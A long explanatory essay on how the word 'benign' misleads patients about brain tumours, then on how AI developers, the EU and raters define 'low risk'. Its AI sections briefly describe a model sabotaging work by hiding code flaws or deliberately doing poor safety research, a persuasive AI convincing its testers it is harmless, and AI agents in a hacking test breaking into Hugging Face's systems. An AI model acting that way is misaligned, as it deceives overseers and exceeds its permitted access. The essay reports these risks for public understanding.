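For many benign growths, taking "not cancer" to mean "nothing to worry about" does little harm. A fibroadenoma, a common benign breast lump, grows in soft tissue that can make room for it, so there is usually little to fear once a doctor has ruled out cancer. Many people learn the word "benign" from a breast lump or a mole, their own or a relative's. What they learn can mislead them about a benign tumour inside the skull, where there is little room for it to grow.

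Even there, much of the relief is justified, and the American survival figures give an idea of how much. Suppose that a patient has just learned that she has a brain tumour, and that the chance of its being non-malignant is three in four. Going by those figures, the added risk of dying within five years is 8.3% if the tumour is non-malignant and 65.2% if it is malignant. Before she knows which it is, her own added risk is

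0.75 × 8.3% + 0.25 × 65.2% ≈ 22.5%

When the pathologist reports that the tumour is non-malignant, her risk falls by nearly two thirds, to 8.3%. She is right to be relieved, but 8.3% is still well above zero, and it doesn't include the disabilities that survivors can be left with.

Step 4 also depends on the person who gave the diagnosis knowing about the other dangers. A surgeon who has studied the scan does, but a pathologist who has only a piece of tissue may not, and has no particular reason to discuss pressure on the brain in a report meant for the surgeon. A patient who reads that report alone therefore can't conclude from the lack of a warning that there is no other danger.

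Patients sometimes read silence in this way. *Perspective of Patients With Metastatic Breast Cancer on Electronic Access to Scan Results* describes a woman who noticed that her latest scan report left something out. "They didn't mention that in the report, so it's probably gone," she reasoned, but then she wondered whether the doctors just hadn't seen it this time. Another woman in the study knew what "progression" and "metastases" meant but couldn't tell what having metastases in three or four bones, rather than one, meant for her. Their experience shows that patients can know the words in a report and still struggle to work out the consequences, though both women had cancer, so it isn't evidence of how patients understand "benign".

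### What a direct test would measure

None of the surveys in the table reports how many of the people who defined "benign" correctly also thought a benign tumour was harmless. Boston's 89% would be the same whether all of those people thought so or hardly any did.

Two of the studies asked questions that come closer. In the South Wales study, "benign" and "in remission" worried people least of the eight terms. A low rating need not be a mistake, since a patient who has just learned she doesn't have cancer ought to be less worried than one whose tumour is progressing. The Colorado researchers asked whether each term was good news, bad news or could be either (Sauer, 2022, *Research Shows Low Patient Comprehension of Terms Commonly Found in Electronic Health Information*). Someone who answers that "benign" is good news may mean "better than cancer" or "harmless".

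Researchers could test directly what people understand by "benign" by first asking them to define it, then asking those who got it right whether a benign brain tumour could kill someone, cause epilepsy or need an operation. Asking the same questions about a benign breast lump would show whether people allow for where a tumour is. Researchers could also give half the participants a diagnosis worded as "benign" and the other half one worded as "not cancer, but it may press on the brain", and compare their answers.

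The results would affect what doctors should do. If most people who know that "benign" means "not cancer" also understand that a benign brain tumour can do serious harm, teaching everyone else the definition would solve much of the problem. If they don't, teaching the definition would save some patients from thinking they have cancer but leave many others unprepared for the harm a benign tumour can do.

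## What has medicine done about the word?

Until 2004, most cancer registries in the United States didn't routinely record benign brain tumours because their job was to count cancer, so patients with these tumours could be missing from the national figures. Registries have since changed what they count, and several specialties have dropped the word "benign". Other doctors want to remove the word "cancer" from diagnoses that they think frighten people into needless surgery.

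### Counting the tumours

Many European registries had long recorded every tumour of the central nervous system. *Incidence of childhood CNS tumours in Britain and variation in rates* gives two reasons: non-malignant tumours can kill, and doctors have disagreed and changed their minds about which tumours are malignant. The Dutch registry, though, left out non-malignant brain tumours until 2000, according to *Survival rates of children and young adolescents with CNS tumors improved*.

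In the United States, only some states collected data on non-malignant brain tumours. CancerNetwork's *Enforced Data Collection on Brain Tumors*, a news report from early 2002, counted 21 that did and 29 that didn't. (It calls the tumours "malignant" when it gives these counts, evidently by mistake.) Without national figures, it was hard to show that the uncounted tumours mattered. SEER's *Non-malignant Brain Tumors* explains that knowledge of them came from hospital studies of 10 to 20 cases, generally without long-term follow-up. Such studies can describe one hospital's patients, but not how many people have the disease.

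Campaigners took the problem to Congress, where Representative Barbara Lee introduced a bill. She estimated that it would cost the CDC an extra $1 million; the agency was then spending about $36 million a year on its registry programme. President Bush signed the *Benign Brain Tumor Cancer Registries Amendment Act* (Public Law 107-260) in October 2002. It required registries funded by the CDC to record benign brain tumours. SEER's *History of CNS Tumor Surveillance & Registration* recounts that SEER and the Commission on Cancer, which accredits hospital cancer programmes, agreed to the same requirement for tumours diagnosed from 1 January 2004.

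Under the new rule, registrars decide whether to report a tumour by checking if it is in the brain or another listed site. They no longer need to know first whether a brain tumour is malignant, though they still record its behaviour. SEER traces the reasoning to Harvey Cushing, an early twentieth-century neurosurgeon, who observed that some brain tumours are malignant because of their cells and others because of their location.

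The old rule would have missed most cases. *An updated histology recode* counted 315,184 new primary brain tumours in one group of American registries between 2004 and 2017, of which 207,294 were non-malignant. The gap is wider among people living with a diagnosis, because patients with non-malignant tumours usually survive longer. CBTRUS (2025), the national brain tumour registry, estimates that about 1.32 million people were living with a brain tumour diagnosis at the end of 2019, about 195,000 of them with a malignant tumour.

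### Deaths still missing from the headlines

The most widely quoted death totals still leave these tumours out. The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Brain Tumors* (2026) estimates that 18,350 Americans will die of brain and spinal cord cancers in 2026. Its figure for new cases would be much higher with benign tumours included, according to the page, which gives no estimate of the deaths they cause. CBTRUS's total of 88,186 deaths between 2018 and 2022 also covers only malignant tumours. A Senate resolution of May 2026, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), repeats the figure of 18,350 and states that a brain tumour can be life-threatening whether malignant or benign.

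A cancer charity has good reason to count only deaths from cancer, but this may leave out more deaths than American figures suggest. In the United States, malignant tumours accounted for 96% of deaths from brain and CNS tumours in 2018. *Incidence, Mortality and Survival Time Trends of Brain and CNS Tumours* counted 3,514 such deaths in the canton of Zurich between 1980 and 2021, of which 532 (15.1%) were from benign or borderline tumours. If the same share applied to the United States, non-malignant tumours would kill about 3,100 people a year there, rather than about 700.

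That estimate isn't reliable, because the Zurich figures go back to a time when brain surgery was more dangerous, and Swiss doctors may fill in death certificates differently. But the gap between 4% and 15% is wide enough to make the American figure doubtful. The 2002 law did little to resolve that doubt, because it improved the count of diagnoses, while death totals still depend on what doctors write on certificates.

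### Access to support

Some help for patients also depends on whether they have cancer. In 2018, brainstrust complained that Macmillan, one of Britain's largest cancer charities, excluded non-malignant brain tumours from its support. Macmillan now offers at least some support to people with these tumours, and may have done so in 2018. Macmillan Cancer Support's *What is a meningioma?* invites people with meningiomas to ring its support line, talk to its specialists online and join its forum. In the forum thread *Benign meningioma and para sinus nasal disease of ethmoid air cells*, a Macmillan nurse answers someone whose scan had shown a benign tumour.

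Financial help may be harder to get. According to *Macmillan Funding and Grants*, Macmillan Cancer Support offers money to people "living with cancer" who live in certain postcodes and are in financial need. Read literally, the phrase "living with cancer" excludes most people with a meningioma, though Macmillan may apply it more generously.

England's rules on free prescriptions make a similar distinction. Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust's *prescription charge exemption cancer patients* explains that anyone having treatment for cancer or its effects can get free prescriptions. A patient with a benign tumour needs another reason to qualify, such as epilepsy that needs continuous medication, which Epilepsy Action's *Eligible people need a valid medical exemption certificate* lists among the qualifying conditions. Someone left with fatigue and double vision but no seizures may have to pay.

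British employment law makes the same distinction. Under the Equality Act 2010, a person with cancer counts as disabled from the day of diagnosis, which protects her against discrimination at work. A person with a benign tumour has to show that it substantially affects her daily life and that the effect has lasted, or is likely to last, at least a year.

Patients also describe gaps in care that no rule explains. According to brainstrust's *brain tumour facts 2026* (2026), only 53% of patients with grade 2 tumours have one fixed contact at the hospital, and up to half of people with low-grade tumours aren't offered mental health support. These figures don't isolate the effect of the word "benign", because many grade 2 tumours are malignant and patients with high-grade tumours may have trouble getting support too.

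### The case for dropping "benign"

brainstrust's 2018 report recommended that people stop using "benign" for these tumours. It quotes a man whose wife had an operation for a benign meningioma. The couple thought that was the end of it, but the tumour reappeared three years later. She has since had two rounds of Gamma Knife treatment, a form of focused radiation, and he says that more surgery is the only option left. brainstrust's *What is a meningioma?* now tells patients that the charity says "non-malignant" because "benign" can devalue the effect of the tumour on someone's life.

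A British petition, *Stop Calling Brain Tumours 'Benign'*, started in April 2025 and had 2,783 signatures by May 2026. The patient who wrote it has permanent hearing loss in one ear, double vision and chronic fatigue, and had to relearn how to walk. It argues that employers and relatives disbelieve patients with "benign" tumours, and that some patients can't get services or benefits. It asks doctors to say "low-grade" or "non-malignant" instead, with a clear explanation.

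"Low-grade" would be a poor replacement, because some low-grade tumours are malignant. "Non-malignant" is safer, and researchers who work with registry data already use it, partly because it covers borderline tumours as well as benign ones. But the change is incomplete, and the Zurich study still uses "benign/borderline".

Not every patient group wants to drop the word. The National Brain Tumor Society's *Benign is Not "Fine"* (2025) describes 13 ways in which these tumours affect people's lives, from seizures to lost jobs, but still calls them benign. The American charity also runs online support sessions under the same slogan. Julia, a patient quoted in the article, would prefer doctors to sort brain tumours into "cancerous" and "noncancerous", because she doesn't believe anything growing in the brain can be harmless. One reason to keep the word is that some patients find it reassuring,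 as the four British charities behind Gale's article acknowledge.

### Two conditions that lost the word

Epilepsy specialists have gone further. One of the most common childhood epilepsies used to be called benign epilepsy with centrotemporal spikes. The spikes are a pattern in recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and doctors thought the condition benign because its seizures normally stop by the late teens. In 2010 a commission of the International League Against Epilepsy, led by Anne Berg, objected that the word hid epilepsy's links to sudden death and to problems with thinking, behaviour and mental health, and worried that doctors and families would be unprepared for them.

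The League's 2017 classification, by Ingrid Scheffer and colleagues, replaced "benign" with two narrower terms. "Self-limited" means the epilepsy is likely to go away by itself, and "pharmacoresponsive" means drugs are likely to control it. The children's condition is now called self-limited epilepsy with centrotemporal spikes. A parent who hears the new name can still expect the seizures to stop, but has less reason to assume that her son's trouble with reading is unrelated. Scheffer and colleagues also dropped "malignant" and "catastrophic" as descriptions of severe epilepsies, so they aimed to reduce needless fear as well as false reassurance.

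"Benign" in "benign intracranial hypertension" originally meant that there was no tumour. John Foley used the name in 1955 for a condition in which the pressure inside the skull is high but scans and other tests find no growth to explain it. The condition mostly affects young women who are overweight, and it can damage the optic nerves. In 1982, James Corbett and colleagues reported that 14 of the 57 patients they had followed, for between 5 and 41 years, had permanent, severe loss of sight. Patients in a specialist's care were probably worse affected than most, but a disease that could do this to a quarter of them was hard to call benign.

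Doctors now generally call benign intracranial hypertension "idiopathic intracranial hypertension". "Idiopathic" means that they don't know the cause, so the name no longer suggests that the condition is mild, but it doesn't indicate the risk of blindness either. The old name remains in the tenth edition of the WHO's *International Classification of Diseases*, which many hospitals still use.

### Taking "cancer" out of the name

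Some cancer specialists worry that patients who hear "cancer" may want surgery they don't need. Screening finds many small growths that count as cancer, or something close to it, but would never have caused trouble. These specialists propose milder names for these growths.

One candidate is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct in the breast but haven't broken out of it. Some cases become invasive cancer and many don't, but most patients have surgery. In *Impact of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Terminology on Patient Treatment Preferences*, Omer, Hwang and colleagues (2013) asked 394 healthy women to imagine having DCIS. Each woman read three versions of the diagnosis, which called it "noninvasive breast cancer", a "breast lesion" or "abnormal cells". After each version, she chose surgery, medication or active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only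 if something changes).

Nickel, Barratt and colleagues (2018) ran a similar study of small thyroid cancers, *Effect of a Change in Papillary Thyroid Cancer Terminology on Anxiety Levels and Treatment Preferences*. Their 550 Australian participants also read three versions in random order. The thyroid column below shows only what people chose after the first version they read.

| Name in the diagnosis | DCIS: chose surgery | Small thyroid cancer: chose surgery |
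|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 47% | 32% |
| Lesion | 34% | 24% |
| Abnormal cells | 31% | 27% |

In both experiments, more people chose surgery when the name included "cancer". The design probably exaggerated the DCIS result, which looks like the stronger of the two. A woman who reads three descriptions in a row can see the name change and may take that as a hint that the disease is different. The thyroid column doesn't have this problem, but its differences are small enough to be due to chance. When Nickel and colleagues pooled all three readings, the difference was larger, with 19.6% choosing to have the whole thyroid removed when the name included "cancer", compared with about 11% for either milder name.

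An Australian experiment with 269 women supports this reading (McCaffery, Nickel and colleagues, 2015, *How different terminology for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) impacts women's concern and treatment preferences*). The researchers first described DCIS to each woman as either "abnormal cells" or "pre-invasive breast cancer cells". The two groups were about equally worried, and 64% of the women preferred watchful waiting. The researchers then gave each woman the other term. Of the women who had started with "abnormal cells", 18% changed their choice to treatment and only 6% changed to watchful waiting. Among those who had started with the cancer term, about as many changed in one direction as in the other.

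So the first name a patient hears may matter less than a later change to a more frightening one. This often happens to real patients, for instance when a doctor talks about abnormal cells and the patient then reads "carcinoma" in the written report. But all three experiments asked people to imagine a diagnosis, and someone who actually has DCIS also has a surgeon's advice and a family's opinions to consider.

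Fewer operations are an improvement only if waiting is safe. For low-risk DCIS, the early evidence is encouraging. In COMET, an American trial that randomly assigned 957 women to standard care or active monitoring, 5.9% of the standard-care group and 4.2% of the monitored group had invasive cancer in the same breast within two years. That follow-up is short, because DCIS can take a decade or more to progress.

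In 2016 an international panel led by Yuri Nikiforov changed the name of one thyroid tumour, replacing "carcinoma" with "neoplasm", a neutral word for a new growth. The panel based the change on 109 patients whose tumours had stayed inside their capsules, all of whom were alive and free of the disease after 10 to 26 years.

Renaming is more contentious for prostate cancer. Scott Eggener and colleagues argued in 2022 that doctors should stop using the word "cancer" for the lowest grade, because it almost never spreads. Jonathan Epstein and Adam Kibel replied that a microscope shows this grade invading neighbouring tissue, and that a needle biopsy can miss a more dangerous area nearby. A man who believes he doesn't have cancer might also skip the follow-up tests that would find that area.

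### The dispute over pituitary adenomas

"Adenoma" means a benign tumour of gland tissue. Asa, Casar-Borota and colleagues (2017) proposed renaming pituitary adenomas "pituitary neuroendocrine tumours", or PitNETs. They argued that "adenoma" understates the disease, since many of these tumours invade the bone and blood vessels around the gland, and some keep returning after treatment. The new name would also be consistent with the naming of tumours of similar hormone-producing cells in other organs.

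A workshop organised by the Pituitary Society, whose members treat these patients, opposed the new name (Ho, Fleseriu and colleagues, 2021). It pointed out that the vast majority of pituitary adenomas don't shorten life. It argued that the new name wouldn't help doctors predict which ones will behave badly, and could make patients with harmless tumours think they have cancer. It recommended keeping "adenoma" until there was better evidence. The WHO adopted PitNET anyway in 2022, along with the malignant behaviour code. A patient with a small tumour that needs only tablets may now be unsure whether to tick "cancer" on an insurance form.

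Both sides have a point, because the name covers tumours that do very different amounts of harm. "Adenoma" is too mild a word when the tumour has grown around an artery, but a name with a malignant code is too alarming for a patient whose tumour was found by chance on a scan and never grows.

### What a new word can and can't do

Dropping "benign" removes one source of false comfort, the word's everyday meaning of "harmless". People can still reason that a tumour is safe because it isn't cancer, and "non-malignant" can lead them to the same conclusion. Brain Tumour Foundation of Canada's *Non-Malignant Brain Tumour Handbook*, which avoids "benign" for its patients' sake, quotes a survivor who recalled that some people, on hearing that the tumour was non-malignant, "acted like we should be celebrating". Jennifer, a patient in the National Brain Tumor Society's article, wishes that people wouldn't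 always ask whether it was cancer, because when she answers no, without anyone having said "benign", they assume that she is fine.

A new word also doesn't change what patients are entitled to. A woman with a meningioma doesn't become eligible for a cancer patient's free prescriptions when her doctor starts calling the tumour "non-malignant". The prescription rule for epilepsy can help her because it is based on the medication she needs. Congress kept "benign" in the title of the registry law, but the law worked because it changed which tumours registries had to report.

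A more alarming name could also do harm. Many people with small meningiomas need only regular scans, and surgery can leave them with lasting damage. If a frightening name makes people keener on surgery, as the thyroid and DCIS experiments tentatively suggest, some of these patients may ask for operations they would be better off without. The experiments can't show whether "non-malignant" would have this effect, because they compared names with and without "cancer", and both "benign" and "non-malignant" rule cancer out. The risk is greater with slogans such as the petition's closing line, "There is no such thing as a benign brain tumour." A patient who has just learned she has a small meningioma could easily take that to mean she has cancer.

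## What does "low risk" mean in an AI evaluation?

Pathologists in different countries mean much the same thing by "benign" because most follow the WHO's classification. AI has no shared classification, so each developer, legislature or rating organisation writes its own definition of "low" or "minimal" risk. Some rate a model, others a product or a way of using it, and they consider different harms. The same system can therefore get a reassuring label from one and an alarming label from another, and both labels can be correct.

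### OpenAI's first scale

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced its scale in December 2023. In its Preparedness Framework, it committed to rating its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories (OpenAI, 2023). The table paraphrases the three lower levels.

| Category | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example twice as fast | Finds and exploits flaws in well-defended systems unaided |
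| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Gives experts real help with a known weapon | Helps people with basic training make one, or an expert invent a new one |
| Persuasion | As persuasive as a low-quality article | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece | As persuasive as someone who can change a whole country |
| Autonomy | Takes single actions when told to | Chains actions together and acquires resources | Carries out open-ended AI research tasks |

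OpenAI called these "risk levels", but the definitions mostly describe what a model can do. They don't cover how many people would try to misuse it or how often they would succeed, which a judgement of risk would normally include. The levels also depend on what the model adds to existing sources, so a model that only repeats what textbooks say about a nerve agent counts as low risk, however deadly the agent is.

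OpenAI explained "low" in general as meaning that a category of risk was "not yet a significant problem". Models rated medium could also be released, and OpenAI expected a model rated medium for persuasion to substantially help scammers and biased journalists, much as a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce would. Its standard for release therefore allowed for some harm.

OpenAI planned to give each category two ratings. The first would come from testing a version of the model without safeguards, tuned for the misuse in question, and the second from repeating the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its second rating was medium or lower in every category, so one higher rating was enough to block release, much as a pathologist grades a mixed tumour by its worst part. OpenAI could continue developing a model rated high, but not one rated critical. A "medium"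 on the second rating could therefore describe a fairly weak model or a dangerous one whose safeguards had done well in testing, and a reader needed both ratings to know which.

OpenAI described its estimates of the levels above low as speculative, and it expected to refine them. It used this scale to rate GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 with no rating above medium.

### From four levels to two

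OpenAI replaced the scale on 15 April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only High and Critical and treats both as capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

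A model with High capability must have safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model with Critical capability must also have safeguards against severe harm during development. The framework has no label for a model below High, so the company now expresses a low rating with a phrase such as "does not reach our High threshold".

OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because the two levels played no part in running the system. This fairly describes the 2023 rules, which allowed a model to be released at either level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts the point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but regrets losing the lower levels, which had let him place models on a scale from 0 to 4 and ask whether medium was as safe as OpenAI assumed.

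In OpenAI's self-improvement category, a model reaches High if its effect on the company's research is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model that gives no help and one that falls just short of this threshold are both below High, so a reader has to go through the test results to tell them apart.

The choice of 2024 as the baseline also matters. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that OpenAI's models would already have been very close to the threshold if measured against 2021. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI does compare its models with tools available in 2021, so a new model can't look harmless just because other recent AI systems offer the same help.

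The requirements that follow a High rating are less fixed. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for a model it still rates High. It would first have to confirm that the release had happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

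### Why persuasion left the framework

The 2025 framework covers three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework no longer covers persuasion, and it moved two subjects to a list for further research: nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

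OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

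Mowshowitz thinks persuasion belonged there. If an AI becomes persuasive enough, he argues, the harm may be impossible to reverse because the people it has persuaded won't want to reverse it. The old critical level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, and such a model could presumably also convince its testers that it was harmless. His argument is much weaker for a model that writes decent opinion pieces, because newspapers, courts and voters have time to respond. But a framework meant to spot dangers early would presumably track progress from that model to the more persuasive one.

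OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to meet legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The risks it covers include "harmful manipulation". The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

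Such definitions can differ widely. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts certain incidents as catastrophic if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people could meet that definition but fall well short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's.

OpenAI also tests its models for more ordinary harms, but reports them differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on deliberately difficult cases involving conversations about self-harm, requests from teenagers and agents that might delete a user's data. It doesn't assign these results a High or Critical rating, so a reader who looks only at the framework's ratings won't learn about them.

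### How a model gets its rating

OpenAI tries to find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, so it tests with the most capable settings and, where necessary, a version that rarely refuses. The automated tests have pass marks fixed in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and other evidence and recommends a rating, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

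Astra's biology tests show how much the conditions matter. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether the model could meaningfully help a novice. Three of the pass marks are based on the scores of roughly the top fifth of human experts. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

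| Test | Pass mark | Score as given | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge of lab work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra fails the tacit-knowledge test by a wide margin or passes it comfortably, depending on how OpenAI treats the refusals. OpenAI used the stricter method, found Astra above the threshold on three of four tests, and treated it as High as a precaution. It said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. "High" here means that OpenAI is acting as though the model can help a novice make a weapon, without having shown that it can.

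The same caution applies to a low rating. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on what Astra would have scored on these questions, but OpenAI still regards its evaluations as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting or further training could bring out more. OpenAI also rated Astra below Critical in biology, and that rating doesn't rule out someone later getting more out of the model than the testers did.

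### The first Critical model

For more than a year, no OpenAI model reached Critical in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated all three models in a new family High for cybersecurity and biology, and below High for self-improvement.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the two tests for that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

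"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached", but OpenAI acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company had expanded its safety tests and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra wherever it could take actions, including during training.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI cleared Astra for release, saying its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. These safeguards included closer monitoring, training to refuse harmful requests, and limits on who could use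 the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra as the most capable model it had made widely available.

The label "Critical" now describes a model's ability and stays the same however good the safeguards are. The claim about the remaining risk is in a separate sentence. Readers could easily take "Critical" to mean that a model is too dangerous to release. That was nearly right under the 2023 rules, when release depended on the rating after safeguards, which had to be medium or lower. OpenAI could also have released Astra under those rules if it was satisfied that the safeguards reduced the risk to medium, so the difference is in the label the public sees.

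Whether OpenAI followed its own plan is debatable. The framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had pointed out that no such standard existed yet.

OpenAI did slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. But the two-week pause followed a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether the controls OpenAI announced in August amount to the missing standard.

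OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it promised to develop the framework further, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced Astra's rating two weeks later. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The 2025 text appears to have remained in force, though OpenAI's practice had moved beyond it.

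### Anthropic's "very low but not negligible"

The developers' policies have much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists shared commitments such as testing a model's full abilities and halting development if safeguards aren't ready. But METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach, so readers can't use one company's definitions to interpret another company's phrases.

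In February 2026, Anthropic published a report in which it judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that the model, on its own initiative, uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might hide a flaw in code or deliberately do poor work on safety research.

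The rating doesn't cover people who deliberately use the model for harm. If a terrorist asked Claude for help with a weapon and got it, that would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't contradict the report. Anthropic assesses weapons risks separately and has separate safeguards for them. A reader who sees only the phrase "low risk" could easily think it covers misuse too.

The phrase also has no number in it. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a one-in-a-million chance of it means one expected death, while a one-in-a-thousand chance means 1,000. Both probabilities could reasonably be called "very low", but most people would feel quite differently about them. Anthropic may have good reason not to give a figure, since there is little to base one on, but the words can make the estimate seem more settled than it is.

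Anthropic wrote the report partly because the model was becoming more capable. Once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic's policy at the time required a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 was below this level but was finding it harder to be sure, so it wrote the report anyway. The policy required no such report for a model clearly below the level, so a rating of "very low but not negligible" does not imply more risk than the lack of a report.

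Later that month, Anthropic revised its policy and committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. The reports are supposed to explain how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and to judge the overall risk.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and includes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

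DeepMind and OpenAI use "critical" differently. DeepMind's first critical level for weapons covers helping people with low or moderate resources, which makes it closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. A reader who compared two system cards by this word alone would think one company was far more worried than the other.

DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Readers can therefore tell a model that is getting close to the critical level from one that isn't, which is some of the information OpenAI's readers lost when it dropped "medium".

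### The European Union's tiers

Official summaries of the EU's AI Act of 2024 usually show a pyramid with four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. The Act's articles ban certain practices, define high-risk systems and require openness about others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, but they don't define a "minimal risk" category. That name comes from the European Commission's explanations, which use it for everything else and usually give spam filters and video games as examples.

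The Act defines risk by likelihood and severity, but nobody has to calculate either for a spam filter. A spam filter is in the bottom tier because it isn't on any of the Act's lists, and the Act imposes no specific duties on its maker. The label "minimal risk" can therefore apply without any examination of the system, whereas a pathologist examines a tumour and rules out cancer before calling it "benign".

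A company can also decide for itself that its system is exempt from the high-risk tier, but it has to document that assessment. Software that helps to select job applicants is normally high-risk, but the Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, and pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

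These tiers mostly apply to uses. A separate part of the Act covers the general-purpose models behind them, and it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A spam filter built on such a model would be in the minimal tier, while the model itself would be in the most heavily regulated class of models. The two classifications are consistent because the filter can do only a little of what the model can do.

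The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

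### Ratings for families and a traffic light

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for its age ratings of films, also rates AI products. Its AI ratings focus on harm to children and teenagers, such as sexual content, dangerous advice and emotional dependence on a chatbot. By September 2025, it had rated Meta AI and Character.AI unacceptable risk, Google's Gemini products for young people high risk, ChatGPT moderate risk and Claude minimal risk.

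Claude's "minimal risk" rating assumes an adult user, because Anthropic intends the product for adults. This condition is easy to miss, and a parent who gave a 12-year-old an account because of the rating would be relying on a judgement about adults. ChatGPT's "moderate" rating doesn't cover every kind of risk. In the same year, OpenAI began to treat some of the models in ChatGPT as High in biology, which matters a lot to someone worried about bioweapons but makes little difference to whether the product suits a teenager. The ratings are advice to parents and have no legal effect.

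Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 that uses the colours of a traffic light. Green means a developer can release a model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Red means suspending development, release or both.

The laboratory then tested a range of recent models in seven areas and found none in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were yellow for persuasion, because they were good at changing people's minds. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most were yellow. A single colour for each model would have hidden these differences, and someone who heard only that no model was red might not guess that so many were yellow.

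### The labels side by side

The table sets out what each reassuring label covers. The omissions in the fourth column are examples.

| Label | What it rates | Harms covered | Not covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: medium or below | A model with its safeguards | Cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Bias, everyday bad advice | OpenAI may release it |
| OpenAI, 2025: below High | A model's ability before safeguards | Severe harm from biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or self-improvement | Persuasion, harm on a smaller scale | No High safeguards required in that category |
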